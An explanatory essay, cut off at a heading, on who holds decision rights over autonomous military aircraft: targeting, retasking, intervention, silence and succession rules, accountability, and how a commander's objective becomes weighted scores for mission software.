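# Who commands autonomous military aircraft: objectives, targets, retasking, intervention and accountability

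## Autonomous military aircraft and how air missions are ordered

An autonomous military aircraft is an unmanned aircraft whose software chooses its own manoeuvres and steps to carry out a task that a person has given it. The United States, Australia, Turkey, China and several European countries have worked on jet-powered ones, many of which would fly and fight beside crewed fighters. People no longer steer the aircraft, but they still decide what it is for, what it may attack and when it must stop. They may make these decisions from the cockpit of another aircraft, a ground station or a headquarters hundreds of miles away. Air forces therefore have to decide who makes each decision, and what the aircraft should do when nobody can communicate with it.

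### What the human does from minute to minute

Most of the well-known drones used in Afghanistan and Iraq are remotely piloted. The crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper sits at a ground station, where a pilot steers with a stick and throttle and a second crew member works the camera. An autopilot can hold height and heading, but the pilot has to carry out any change of plan.

A pre-programmed aircraft flies a route that people loaded before take-off, roughly as a cruise missile does. The human operator mostly watches during the flight. If a new enemy radar appears along the route, the aircraft keeps going until somebody sends it a different route.

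A human gives an autonomous aircraft a task, such as patrolling an area or escorting another aircraft, and checks from time to time that the aircraft is doing it. The software works out the steps needed to carry out the task. Shield AI, an American company that makes such software, advertises that its product can reroute around no-fly zones, avoid obstacles and cope with unexpected conditions without human help, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026).

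Which of these an aircraft is depends on its software rather than its airframe. Engineers split that software in two. Flight autonomy handles the basic controls, keeping the aircraft stable and carrying out set routines such as taking off, holding a flight path and landing. Mission autonomy turns a task into manoeuvres, sensor use and proposals. General Atomics, a Californian drone maker, had already flown its YFQ-42A jet with push-button take-offs and landings. In February 2026 it handed the aircraft to mission software from Collins Aerospace for more than four hours. This changed the human's job on the same aircraft: an operator on the ground sent commands, and the software worked out how to fly them.

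In the Air & Space Forces Association panel discussion *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen called the mission software "the pilot in the seat". Jensen then commanded the US Air Force unit that works out how to use these jets, which treats the software much like a student pilot. The software first has to stay in its airspace and avoid other aircraft, and harder tasks come later. The Air Force prefers the term "semi-autonomous", which is reasonable because a person still sets the task.

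### The American programme in December 2026

The US Air Force's name for its new jets is collaborative combat aircraft, or CCAs: jet-powered autonomous aircraft that fight alongside crewed fighters. Five companies bid for the first batch, Increment 1. In April 2024 the service kept two of them, General Atomics with the YFQ-42A and Anduril, a younger defence company, with the YFQ-44A. The two aircraft first flew in August and October 2025. (The Y marks a prototype. Production aircraft drop it, and the press now uses both forms.)

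On 17 June 2026 the Air Force gave Anduril and General Atomics production contracts, four months ahead of schedule. The contracts cover the first three lots, which Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the programme, expects to yield at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026). The Air Force was to award the first lot after approval of the 2027 budget, in which it requested $996.5 million to start buying. The price of each aircraft is secret. Helfrich told reporters only that it meets or beats the goal of a third of the cost of an F-35, or about $30 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. By September the service had a new goal of at least 500 aircraft by 2032, according to Trevithick's *Fleet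 Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (2026). In the long run it wants about 1,000.

The Air Force buys the mission software separately, so it has ordered the aircraft about a year before it will choose their main software. Six companies hold a six-year contract that lets them compete for the work. Three, Anduril, Shield AI and Collins, won places in the first of two six-month contests, and the Air Force plans to pick a main supplier by summer 2027. It can still license software from any of the six after that, and it will pay the full fee only if the software gives operators what they need, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

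The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) makes the separate purchase possible. It is a government-owned standard for how mission software connects to an aircraft, and every supplier must comply with it so that one company's software can run on another company's jet. On 24 February 2026, a YFQ-44A flew using Shield AI's Hivemind software, then switched to a second mission autonomy package without landing.

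Programmers can fix an aircraft's bad behaviour quickly, and Jensen hopes that one day his unit will report a fault after a flight and receive corrected software the next morning. But a pilot who learned on Monday how the aircraft behaves may find that it behaves differently on Tuesday. When asked at the same panel how people would keep up with such changes, Brigadier General David Epperson, who commanded the Air Force's main tactics and training centre, said, "We're not there yet." Until people can keep up, it seems unwise to let the limits on an aircraft depend on a pilot's sense of how one version of its software behaves.

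The mission software will at first handle only air-to-air weapons and communication with crewed aircraft, which includes taking tasks from their pilots and sending back sensor data (FlightGlobal, 2026). During testing in April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. General Atomics traced the accident to an autopilot that had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, which puts the fault in the basic flight controls rather than the software that interprets a mission. Flights resumed in May after a software fix.

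Progress was faster in the autumn. In October, for the first time, an F-22 pilot controlled one of Anduril's jets from the cockpit (Trevithick 2026, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*). News came in November that Hivemind had flown several CCAs in formation and through tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). By early December, a YFQ-42 had also launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile (Singsit 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*).

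These events were all small. The first large one is Emerald Flag, an exercise that the Air Force's 96th Test Wing has led from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida since 2020. It focuses on communications, particularly whether aircraft, ships, ground units and satellites can pass information to one another fast enough to be useful, according to Rodriguez's report on an earlier edition, *Emerald Flag returns, combines with Orange Flag*. Two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew roughly 1,785 miles from Nevada to Eglin at the start of December 2026 (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*). The CCAs are due to join older and newer crewed fighters in a practice attack on enemy air power, and to run through the whole chain of steps live for the first time.

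It is too early for results, and expectations inside the service are modest. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the experimental unit's director of operations, said in September that the event would be small. He wanted to learn, among other things, whether the radio works and whether the button a pilot presses to mark a target works. Such exercises are meant to answer these questions, but they are basic ones to leave open after production contracts have been signed.

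Other countries have comparable aircraft. Boeing initially developed the MQ-28 Ghost Bat for the Royal Australian Air Force, and it flew with an American F-15EX fighter at a Pacific exercise in 2026 (D'Urso, 2026, *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield*). Turkey has the Kızılelma, a jet-powered unmanned fighter from the drone maker Baykar that first flew in December 2022. China unveiled the FH-97A in 2022 as a companion for crewed fighters such as the J-20, according to *Cockpit or Command Center*, a study of who should control CCAs by the Washington think tank CSIS. France, Germany and Spain reached a 3.2-billion-euro agreement in December 2022 for the Future Combat Air System, a plan to pair a new crewed fighter with unmanned aircraft.

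### How a headquarters orders an air mission

Military pilots rarely choose their own missions. Under the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Air Operations* (2019), a joint force commander commands all the land, sea and air forces in an operation and normally appoints an air component commander to run the air side. The air component commander works from an air operations centre, the headquarters that plans, orders and follows a campaign's air missions. It has divisions for strategy, combat plans, intelligence and reconnaissance, air transport, and current operations.

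The centre's main product is the air tasking order, a document that assigns missions to aircraft for a set period, usually 24 hours. Staff write it in a cycle of six stages:

1. Objectives, effects and guidance. The joint force commander sets the objectives. The air component commander consults the heads of the other components and recommends what share or priority each kind of air operation should have in the total air effort.
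2. Target development. Planners match possible targets to the objectives. A targeting effects team reviews and ranks the targets and checks that each attack fits the joint force commander's guidance, and the joint force commander approves the ranked list.
3. Weaponeering and allocation. Staff in the air operations centre estimate what each available weapon would do to each target. The master air attack plan team takes the results, and planners settle how many flights each type of aircraft will make for each task.
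4. Production and dissemination. A production team writes the air tasking order and sends it to the units, together with special instructions.
5. Execution planning and force execution. Squadrons plan their missions in detail and fly them. The air component commander directs the whole force and can redirect aircraft.
6. Assessment. Staff at several levels of command judge what the missions achieved, often over many days, and their findings feed into every other stage.

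Detailed planning usually starts 72 hours before the flying, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Contingency and Crisis Execution* (2016). Since a new order comes into force every day, the centre works on at least five at once: one under assessment, one being flown, one in production, one in detailed planning and one whose objectives are being set. An aircraft that takes off on Thursday may be following guidance that a commander gave on Monday.

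When a target appears suddenly or may soon move, the centre can use what the Air Force calls dynamic targeting instead of waiting three days. Staff and crews go through the usual steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) within the fifth stage, and can attack within minutes of receiving the information.

Autonomous aircraft would probably not make the slow part of this cycle unnecessary. The Air Force attributes the cycle's length to physical limits: ground crews need time to prepare aircraft, aircrews need time to plan, and airfields may be far from the fighting. Software removes some of the aircrews' planning time and, as Jensen pointed out, needs no food, rest or practice flights. But people still have to fuel and arm the jet, and decide days ahead what it should carry. CSIS expects the tasking cycle to determine which weapons and sensors a CCA takes off with, while its use in the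 air may have to change at short notice.

Once the aircraft are airborne, two more people can give them tasks, the flight lead and the ground operator. The flight lead is the pilot in charge of a group of aircraft, and in the American plan will often direct CCAs as well as crewed fighters. In the tests Jensen described, the pilot tapped commands into a tablet, a data link carried them to the mission software, and a reply showed whether the aircraft was doing what the pilot asked. The ground operator can also send tasks, as one did in the February test of the YFQ-42A, and unlike the flight lead doesn't have to fly a fighter at the same time.

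A CCA could take instructions from a cockpit, a ground station or the air operations centre. CSIS recommends giving control to the flight lead when a mission needs quick adjustments, and to the command centre when many aircraft must concentrate on one objective. That is sensible, but a single mission can need both kinds of control within the same hour.

### In, on and out of the loop

People who discuss military autonomy often classify machines by the human's position relative to "the loop", the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve an action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts and no one is in a position to intervene.

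These labels work fairly well for a machine that does one thing, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, but an aircraft does many things at once. A CCA might need the flight lead's permission to fire a missile but not to change course around bad weather. It might also have to swerve to avoid a collision before anyone could respond. The human is then in the loop for the missile, on the loop for the course and out of the loop for the swerve, all on the same flight. Calling the whole aircraft "human on the loop" would hide that it cannot fire without permission, which is the fact most people care about.

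Epperson spoke of "human on the loop" opportunities to build trust in autonomy with VISTA, a modified F-16 that software can fly with a pilot aboard. The person on the loop in that aircraft sits in the cockpit and can take the controls. A flight lead supervising a CCA through a tablet from several miles away would also be described as "on the loop", but would have much less power to intervene.

Humans on the loop differ just as widely in how much time and attention they have. The term covers both someone with a minute to spare and one aircraft to watch, and a fighter pilot who glances at a screen during an air battle. Jensen said that the mental burden of managing extra aircraft in a formation is currently "quite high", although he expects it to fall as the software improves. If an enemy jams the data link, a human who was on the loop is out of it, even though nobody decided to change that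 person's role.

The three labels also do not identify which human is meant. If an order required only "a human on the loop", the flight lead, the ground operator and the air operations centre could each assume that one of the others was watching.

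## What a decision right is and which ones a command model must assign

A decision right is the authority of a named role to make one kind of decision within stated limits. A flight lead might hold the right to permit a missile shot at a mobile launcher, in one area and before a set time. That right doesn't let the flight lead attack a bridge or reassign the aircraft to another mission. A command model is the set of all such rights over an aircraft, with the rules for using them, so it specifies who makes each decision, which an order for "a human on the loop" does not.

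### Authority, ability and responsibility

A ground operator's console may be able to redirect every aircraft on the screen, but that ability doesn't give the operator the authority to do so. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot controlled one of Anduril's jets in flight, which showed that a fighter cockpit could send the commands. Engineers can't settle the separate question of which commands a fighter pilot is allowed to send in a war.

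An aircraft may also be able to do more than it is allowed to do. Nissen and Place wrote in *Computational Experimentation to Understand C2 for Teams of Autonomous Systems and People* (2014; C2 is command and control) that policy already limited many autonomous systems more than technology did. By then a Global Hawk surveillance drone had flown itself non-stop from California to Australia, and an experimental combat drone, the X-47B, had taken off from an aircraft carrier and landed on one.

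A person can hold a decision right without being able to exercise it. If a data link fails, the flight lead still has the right to call the aircraft home but cannot do so. An air force therefore needs to arrange both the right and the ability, separately. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, NSPM-11, a US presidential memorandum on AI, places accountability at every level of command and also requires "controllability", which means that people can monitor what a system brings about and correct it. A reliable stop button would provide much of that control, but somebody would still have to decide who has the right to use it.

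Command is the authority over people and units that comes with an appointment. It is broader than a decision right, because a commander holds many decision rights and can delegate some of them. Control is following what forces are doing and steering them towards what the commander wants. American doctrine confusingly uses "operational control" and "tactical control" to name grades of authority over a unit. An officer with tactical control of a squadron may direct its movements during a mission, but this doesn't determine who may approve firing a particular missile at a particular truck.

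Responsibility is the duty to answer for what happened. It doesn't simply pass to someone else with the decision right, because a commander who delegates a decision still answers for having delegated it. Nissen and Place found it unclear whom to hold accountable when an aircraft flies a mission by itself, and listed the commander, the operator, the engineer and the manufacturer as candidates. Recording who held which right establishes which of the four had a decision to make, but it won't settle who is accountable.

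### Alberts and Hayes

David Alberts and Richard Hayes, who wrote for the Pentagon's Command and Control Research Program, brought the idea of decision rights into command theory. *Understanding Command and Control* (2006) describes any command arrangement by how it allocates decision rights, how its members interact and how it distributes information. Decision rights may belong to one person or to everyone, members may communicate only up and down a hierarchy or with anyone they like, and information may go only to those with an approved need for it or to anyone who looks. A traditional headquarters is near the restrictive end of all three ranges. Alberts and Hayes were interested in how far organisations could usefully move towards the other end.

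The three are worth considering together because a right is of little use to someone who lacks the information to exercise it. Suppose an air force lets flight leads approve targets, but only the air operations centre has the photographs that show a school beside the road. The air force can send the photographs to the flight leads or move the right to the centre. If it does neither, a flight lead may approve a target without knowing the school is there.

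Alberts and Hayes say that people hold a decision right if others accept them as the authority on a choice, whether the acceptance comes from law, custom or force of personality. This describes well how organisations really behave, since a respected old pilot may settle arguments that the rules leave to someone else. But an armed aircraft needs a stricter definition. Rights over weapons need to be formal and written, because mission software can't recognise force of personality and an investigator shouldn't have to assess it.

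The scheme is also coarse. It can show that one air force spreads its decisions more widely than another, but a pilot whose autonomous aircraft has stopped responding needs something more specific. Nissen and Place thought that there was almost no theory about which arrangement of people and machines would work best, and that testing the many options with real units would take too long and cost too much, so they built computer models of the organisations instead. A single invented mission is much cruder than such models, but it is enough to show where a set of rules has gaps.

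### An invented mission

The following mission is invented. No air force has flown it, and the details of who holds which right are illustrative.

A flight lead in a crewed fighter directs four autonomous aircraft that are hunting mobile missile launchers. The aircraft are to search an area of 40 by 60 kilometres for 90 minutes. A ground operator can also send them commands, and the air operations centre follows the mission remotely.

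- At minute 20, aircraft 2 reports a launcher near a village.
- At minute 35, the operations centre wants two of the aircraft to leave and protect a tanker, the aircraft that refuels others in flight.
- At minute 40, aircraft 4 turns unexpectedly.
- At minute 50, the link to aircraft 3 fails.
- Later, somebody finds a civilian truck destroyed.

The four aircraft have 2,400 square kilometres to search, or 600 each. If two leave, the remaining two must search 1,200 each. Sending aircraft to help the tanker therefore makes it more likely that a launcher escapes, even though the request involves no weapon and no fault.

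### The six parts of a right

To specify a decision right fully, an air force must state who holds it, what it covers, under what conditions it applies, what happens if the holder does not respond, who takes over from the holder, and what record is kept. A right that lacks any of these may work well in routine operations, so the omission can remain until something goes wrong.

The holder should be a role rather than a person, because people change shifts and pilots get shot down. Suppose nobody has assigned the right to stop aircraft 4. When it turns at minute 40, the flight lead assumes the ground operator ordered the turn, and the ground operator assumes the flight lead did, so neither presses the stop button, although both have one that works. Assigning the right to both without saying whose order takes priority is hardly better, since one may send the aircraft left while the other sends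 it right.

The holder of a right to kill has to be able to explain the decision afterwards and suffer for a bad one, and software can't do the second. Nissen and Place asked when people should work under autonomous systems, and called the usual preference for human control "often naïve" because machines in charge had produced better results in some circumstances. They may be right about the results, but it still seems better to say that a person holds the right and the software works out the details under it, as aircraft 2 does when it picks a search pattern.

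The scope of a decision right is the set of aircraft, targets, weapons, places and times it covers. If the flight lead has permission to attack "launchers", it is unclear whether that includes the lorry that carries spare missiles or the van in which the crew sleeps. A missile unit may have several such vehicles, and some of them look like civilian vehicles from the air. If the scope is vague, two careful officers can read the same permission differently and not discover the disagreement until one of them has fired.

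Conditions are the facts that must hold before the holder may use the right. Without them, a permission that was sensible at minute 20 remains in force at minute 26, when a bus has stopped beside the launcher. Someone must also be able to check them. "If the area is safe" leaves the holder to guess what the commander would have called safe. Everyone can tell whether a condition like "if an image less than two minutes old shows no people within 300 metres" is met, though those limits may be wrong for a particular weapon.

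Planners can easily forget to set a rule for what silence means, because everybody in a planning room answers. At minute 35, the flight lead may still be busy with the launcher near the village and not reply to the operations centre. Treating silence as consent would send two aircraft away in the middle of a possible attack, while treating it as refusal would leave the tanker without protection. Either rule is defensible for retasking, provided that both sides know which one applies. The choice is much easier for weapons, where an unanswered request to fire should mean no unless somebody with the authority to grant permission has done so in advance.

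A successor takes over when the holder can no longer act. The silence rule covers the next minute, but succession has to work for the rest of the mission. It needs a clear trigger, such as a set time without contact. Otherwise the ground operator may hesitate to take over from a flight lead who might come back on the radio. Sometimes the best entry is "nobody", meaning that the right lapses. A blank entry, by contrast, could leave four armed aircraft in the air with no one sure they are allowed to recall them. Jamming makes succession harder because it may also cut off the successor.

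The record is the information kept from a mission so that people can later reconstruct a decision. After the truck is found, an investigator will want to know whether the flight lead approved a shot at it, an aircraft mistook it for something else, or another force destroyed it. A log of button presses can show that the flight lead approved "target 7" at a certain second, but not why, unless the system also kept the image on the tablet at the time. An air force must therefore decide before take-off what to keep.

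### The rights in the invented mission

The table gives one possible allocation. An air force could reasonably assign several of these rights to different people, but it would have to fill in every cell again.

| Right | Holder | Scope | Conditions | If the holder is silent | Successor | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the objective | Air component commander | Purpose, area and length of the hunt | Before take-off, or by a formal change to the order | Existing objective stands | Deputy commander | Tasking order and every change |
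| Validate a target | Targeting officer in the operations centre | Mobile launchers in the search area | Recent image, check for civilians, legal advice | No attack | Deputy targeting officer | Image, reasons and time |
| Release a weapon | Flight lead | One weapon at one validated launcher | Positive identification; no change since validation | No shot | Nobody: the right lapses | What the flight lead saw and approved |
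| Reassign aircraft within the hunt | Flight lead | All four aircraft, inside the search area | Aircraft not in the middle of an attack | Aircraft keep their tasks | Ground operator | Old task, new task and time |
| Retask aircraft to another mission | Duty officer in the operations centre | At most two of the four | Flight lead has reported what each aircraft is doing | Aircraft keep their tasks | Deputy duty officer | Order, reason and flight lead's reply |
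| Intervene | Flight lead | Veto, abort or take over any of the four | None for a veto or abort; only one person may take over | Aircraft continues but may not fire | Ground operator, after ten seconds without a reply | Who acted, when, and what the aircraft did next |
| Open a review | Officer outside the mission's chain of command | All records of the mission | Any report of civilian harm or a lost aircraft | Unit preserves all records | Next higher headquarters | Evidence and findings |

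Under these rules, the flight lead can't fire on the report from aircraft 2 alone. The targeting officer must first validate the launcher, and the flight lead must then be reasonably certain that the object in view is the same one. Different people make the two decisions because the operations centre is more likely to know about the village and the flight lead is more likely to have the latest picture. Splitting the decisions takes time, and a mobile launcher may drive away before both are made.

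Filling in the cells also exposes mistakes before the mission. Here the duty officer may take two aircraft for the tanker only once the flight lead has reported what each aircraft is doing. A flight lead who is too busy to report can block the order, though nobody meant to grant a veto. The air force could remove this veto by letting the condition expire after a minute.

The table divides retasking into two rights, although the same button might control both. The flight lead can move aircraft within the hunt but can't release them from it. The duty officer can withdraw two of them but can't tell the other two where to search.

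When the link to aircraft 3 fails, almost the whole "silent" column applies to it at once. The aircraft keeps its objective and its current task, and it may not fire. That is tolerable for a few minutes but a poor plan for the remaining 40 minutes, during which the aircraft will use up fuel and the situation on the ground may change.

The table has no row for blame over the truck, because answering for an error isn't a decision that someone makes during the mission. Commanders also can't delegate it the way they can delegate the right to move an aircraft. The closest right in the table is the right to open a review, which belongs to someone who had no part in the hunt.

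### Owning aircraft and commanding them

The table also leaves out who bought the aircraft. American law makes the services, such as the Army and the Air Force, responsible for recruiting, training and equipping forces. The combatant commands, joint headquarters that each cover a region or a type of task, direct those forces in operations. Similarly, Australia's air force trains and equips squadrons, and a Chief of Joint Operations commands them when they deploy. The US Air Force can therefore own a CCA while its procurement officers have no say over where that aircraft flies in a war.

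A new American headquarters makes this division harder to see. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, with a four-star commander and "service-like authorities" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It is to be a functional combatant command, responsible for a type of task rather than a region (*Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech*, 2026). Its name and form both suggest that it will direct autonomous aircraft in battle.

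Most of what the Pentagon has announced about the command suggests that it will be a supplier. Its purpose is to build and provide autonomous and robotic systems for the whole military, according to Reuters' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command, and a buying office leads the project. Hegseth set up that office earlier in 2026 through a Department of War memorandum, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, in which he complained that the United States had been slow to field drones in large numbers.

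The command's mission now has official approval. Project Agincourt's two leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, set it out in a memo of 30 November. Vincent (2026) obtained the memo and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command must bring the armed forces and industry together to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". It must also "deliver persistent combat power", which could mean supplying that power to other commanders or using it itself. The wording does not give anyone the right to validate a target or release a weapon.

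Hegseth may not want a clean separation between buying drones and commanding them. At the announcement he promised to "fuse procurement with operations at scale", so that the people who use drones and the engineers who build them can learn from each other quickly. That aim is reasonable, given how fast drone designs have changed in Ukraine, but it doesn't require the buyer to command the aircraft. US Special Operations Command has long bought specialised equipment for its own troops, while regional commanders usually direct those troops in the field. AutoWarCom could follow the same pattern, but that is a guess until somebody writes down its decision rights.

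The November memo has a tight timetable. West and Strasiser wanted implementation guidance to reach the forces by 4 December 2026, along with direction to the services on careers in robotics. They are to consult Congress by the end of December about the command's powers, including the power to buy equipment. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to have its first working capability by 1 October 2027. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up its own subordinate command to work with the new command.

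Congress could upset this plan, because a new combatant command of this kind needs legislation. The idea has some support in the Senate, where the Armed Services Committee put a four-star command for robot warfare into its version of the annual defence bill in June, before Hegseth's announcement (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). Funding is less certain, because the money to start the command was to come from a separate budget bill whose passage was in doubt in October (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*).

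If Congress passes no law, West and Strasiser wrote, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". That means Hegseth can delegate to the new headquarters only the powers he already holds, and any others would have to come from Congress. Likewise, a flight lead who has no right to release weapons can't pass that right to the ground operator.

Two other bodies have similar names. One is the Army's Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (FASCOM), which Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle ordered the day after Hegseth's speech. *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that his memo also puts one office in charge of buying the Army's priority autonomous systems. *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* (Demarest, 2026) reports that Telle wants autonomous systems in at least six kinds of Army formation,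 including aviation and armour, and more posts for drone specialists. These measures concern how one service is equipped and organised. Telle named no leader, base or starting date in the memo, and an Army spokesman said the command's mission would be announced later.

The other body, the SOUTHCOM Autonomous Warfare Command, is closer to combat. US Southern Command, which directs American military operations in the Caribbean, Central America and South America, announced it on 21 April 2026, five months before Hegseth's speech (SOUTHCOM, 2026). It is to use unmanned systems against threats in that region, including drug cartels. Stassis (2026) noted in *US Southern Command stands up autonomous unit* that Southern Command gave no date for when the new body would be ready. If the invented hunt for missile launchers took place in this region, the new command's officers might well appear in the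 "holder" column of the table, whereas the Army's and the Pentagon's new commands would more probably have supplied the aircraft or trained the people.

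## The right to set objectives

An objective is the result a commander wants from a mission. Suppose the objective of the invented hunt for missile launchers is to keep missiles off a port for 90 minutes while ships unload. A task is work meant to achieve that result, such as searching the 40-by-60-kilometre area. A constraint limits how the aircraft may do the work, such as the requirement that they stay inside the area and at least 3 kilometres from the village. A target is a particular thing that somebody may attack, such as the launcher that aircraft 2 reports at minute 20.

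A mission can easily achieve one of these without the others. If the launcher crews see the aircraft, drive into a tunnel and stay there until the ships have gone, the mission meets its objective without destroying any target. The aircraft could also search every square kilometre of its area, obey every constraint and still fail if a launcher fires from just outside.

The right to set the objective is therefore the right to decide what counts as success. In the invented mission, the air component commander holds that right and will probably set the objective in a sentence or two. Software needs a more exact definition of success, and the people who supply it may end up deciding part of the objective themselves.

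### Mission command

Armed forces have long needed a way to give orders to people they can't watch. In mission command, a superior states the purpose of an operation and its limits, and leaves the method to subordinates. Historians usually trace the idea to the Prussian army of the nineteenth century. The main tool of mission command is the commander's intent, a short statement of the purpose and desired result that guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits the situation.

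*Dynamic Command, De-Centralized Execution*, by Butler, Dee and four other US Air Force captains, gives examples from air warfare. In the campaign against Islamic State, pilots knew that one purpose was to cripple the group's economy. A pilot who came across a convoy of fuel trucks near an oil facility would see that attacking it served this purpose, even if nobody had planned the attack. But the pilot still had to call the air operations centre for final approval. Knowing the objective helped pilots suggest good targets but did not give them the right to attack one.

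General Charles Horner, who ran the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, gave a wing based in Turkey its own area and orders that stated a purpose, but kept the power to redirect the wing. The wing also received the daily air tasking order. When its squadrons compared the aircraft they had with what the tasking order required, the broader orders made more sense more often than not.

In the Pacific in the Second World War, General George Kenney's orders ran to two or three pages. He and his subordinates also exchanged personal letters, which clarified the orders and gave him honest reports. Butler and colleagues contrast this with the German air force in the Battle of Britain, whose leaders never settled how they would win control of the air and kept changing targets. Butler and colleagues chose these cases to argue for delegation, and Germany had other problems in 1940, including poor intelligence.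 The letters are still relevant to autonomous aircraft, since Kenney could keep his orders short partly because his officers could write back and ask what he meant.

### Whether software can take such orders

The argument for giving orders to software in the same way goes roughly like this:

1. A commander who can't direct a subordinate's every move should state the purpose and the limits, and leave the method to the subordinate.
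2. Commanders can't direct every move of autonomous aircraft, because the aircraft are numerous and fast and an enemy may jam the link.
3. A subordinate can choose a good method only by grasping the purpose well enough to notice when the plan has stopped serving it.
4. Mission software grasps purpose that well.
5. Commanders should therefore give mission software a purpose and limits, and leave the method to it.

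Few officers would dispute that they have to delegate some decisions to an aircraft they can't reach. The claim that software understands purpose as a trained officer does is harder to defend.

When the shared autonomy software of the collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) programme first controlled a CCA in live flight, its task was to hold a height and speed inside an area drawn on a map. The software had to work out which way to turn to stay inside, and it made an inappropriate turn. Major Greg Search, the first US Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, ordered the aircraft onto a pre-planned heading to lower the risk of a collision. Search (2026) notes in *A Rulebook for Surprises* that the task would have been easy for a human or an ordinary autopilot.

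One bad turn on a first flight is weak evidence about later software, which by November 2026 was flying several CCAs through air combat tactics. Search's other observation, that different things are hard for software and for people, will probably stay true longer. Software that has learned to support ground troops inside a rectangular area may adapt to a strike mission more easily than to the same support mission in an area of another shape. A flight lead can hold a human wingman to the assumptions any reasonable person would make, but can't count on software to make them. Search writes that even ten thousand years of perfect training data would not prevent an error if the latest update contained a bug.

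Large language models make the claim more plausible than it was a few years ago. A good one could almost certainly work out why fuel trucks matter in a campaign against an enemy's economy. But the model that reads the order may be separate from the software that flies the aircraft, and that software would then get only what the model passes on. An officer also knows many things that aren't written in the order, such as which mistakes the commander would never forgive, and can ask when the order is unclear.

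So the fourth premise is too strong, but it is reasonable to say that software can serve a purpose if people have spelled out beforehand the trade-offs an officer would have inferred. That makes mission command for software more laborious than it sounds, because the commander's staff have to do in advance much of the thinking that a good subordinate would do on the spot.

### From an order to a score

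Suppose the commander writes, "Keep missiles off the port until the ships have unloaded." One way to translate this order for a machine has four steps.

1. **Goal.** The planner picks things the aircraft can measure. No sensor can count missiles that were never fired, so the planner settles for two substitutes: keeping a launcher in view once an aircraft has found it, and searching new ground.
2. **Weights.** The planner gives each substitute a number that states how much it matters compared with the other.
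3. **Hard limits.** The planner lists what no plan may do, however well it scores. Here the aircraft must stay inside the area, keep 3 kilometres from the village and fire nothing without permission.
4. **Ranked tasks.** The software compares possible plans and turns the best one into an ordered list for each aircraft. For example, aircraft 2 might have to watch the launcher first and go back to its search once somebody else is watching.

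The comparison in the last step is a small piece of mathematics. The software chooses the plan p that maximises

score(p) = w₁ × T(p) + w₂ × G(p)

among the plans that break no hard limit. T is the chance that the launcher is still in view when the targeting officer has finished checking it, and G is the share of its planned ground that the aircraft searches in the next ten minutes. The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1.

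At minute 20, aircraft 2 has just found the launcher and has three plans to choose from. All the numbers are invented.

| Plan for aircraft 2 | T | G | Score with weights 0.55 and 0.45 | Score with weights 0.54 and 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle the launcher | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.585 | 0.578 |
| Keep searching and look back once | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.580 | 0.584 |
| Fly low over the village for a better view | 0.95 | 0.50 | Breaks a hard limit | Breaks a hard limit |

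The aircraft circles the launcher under the first pair of weights but flies off under the second, leaving the launcher with a better-than-even chance of getting away. The order, task, limits and target are the same in both cases, and the only difference is that someone moved a hundredth from one weight to the other.

A change this small matters only when two plans score almost the same. If w₁ were 0.7, the planner could alter it by several hundredths and the aircraft would still keep circling. But an aircraft makes many choices in 90 minutes, and some will be between plans with close scores. Those plans may still differ significantly in how safe they are for the people at the port, because the two substitutes measure that safety only roughly.

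The low pass would have scored 0.748 with the first pair of weights, far more than either permitted plan, and only the hard limit rules it out. If the planner had instead applied a penalty of 0.1 for flying too close to the village, the low pass would have scored 0.648 and won. With a penalty of 0.2, it would have lost to circling. A plan that scores high enough can win despite a penalty, so moving the village from the list of limits to the list of penalties changes what the aircraft may do near people's homes, though the change might look like a minor cleanup in a settings file.

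A planner could avoid weights by ranking the aims strictly, so that watching a launcher always comes before searching. A strict ranking is easier to explain to a commander, but an enemy with four convincing decoys could stop the search, because each aircraft would circle one.

Real mission software may not store these numbers in a settings file. If programmers train it by trial and error in a simulator, they put the weights into the reward it receives during training, and the weights shape how the finished software behaves. A commander who disliked the balance then couldn't correct it on the morning of the mission by changing 0.54 to 0.55.

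### Who sets the weights

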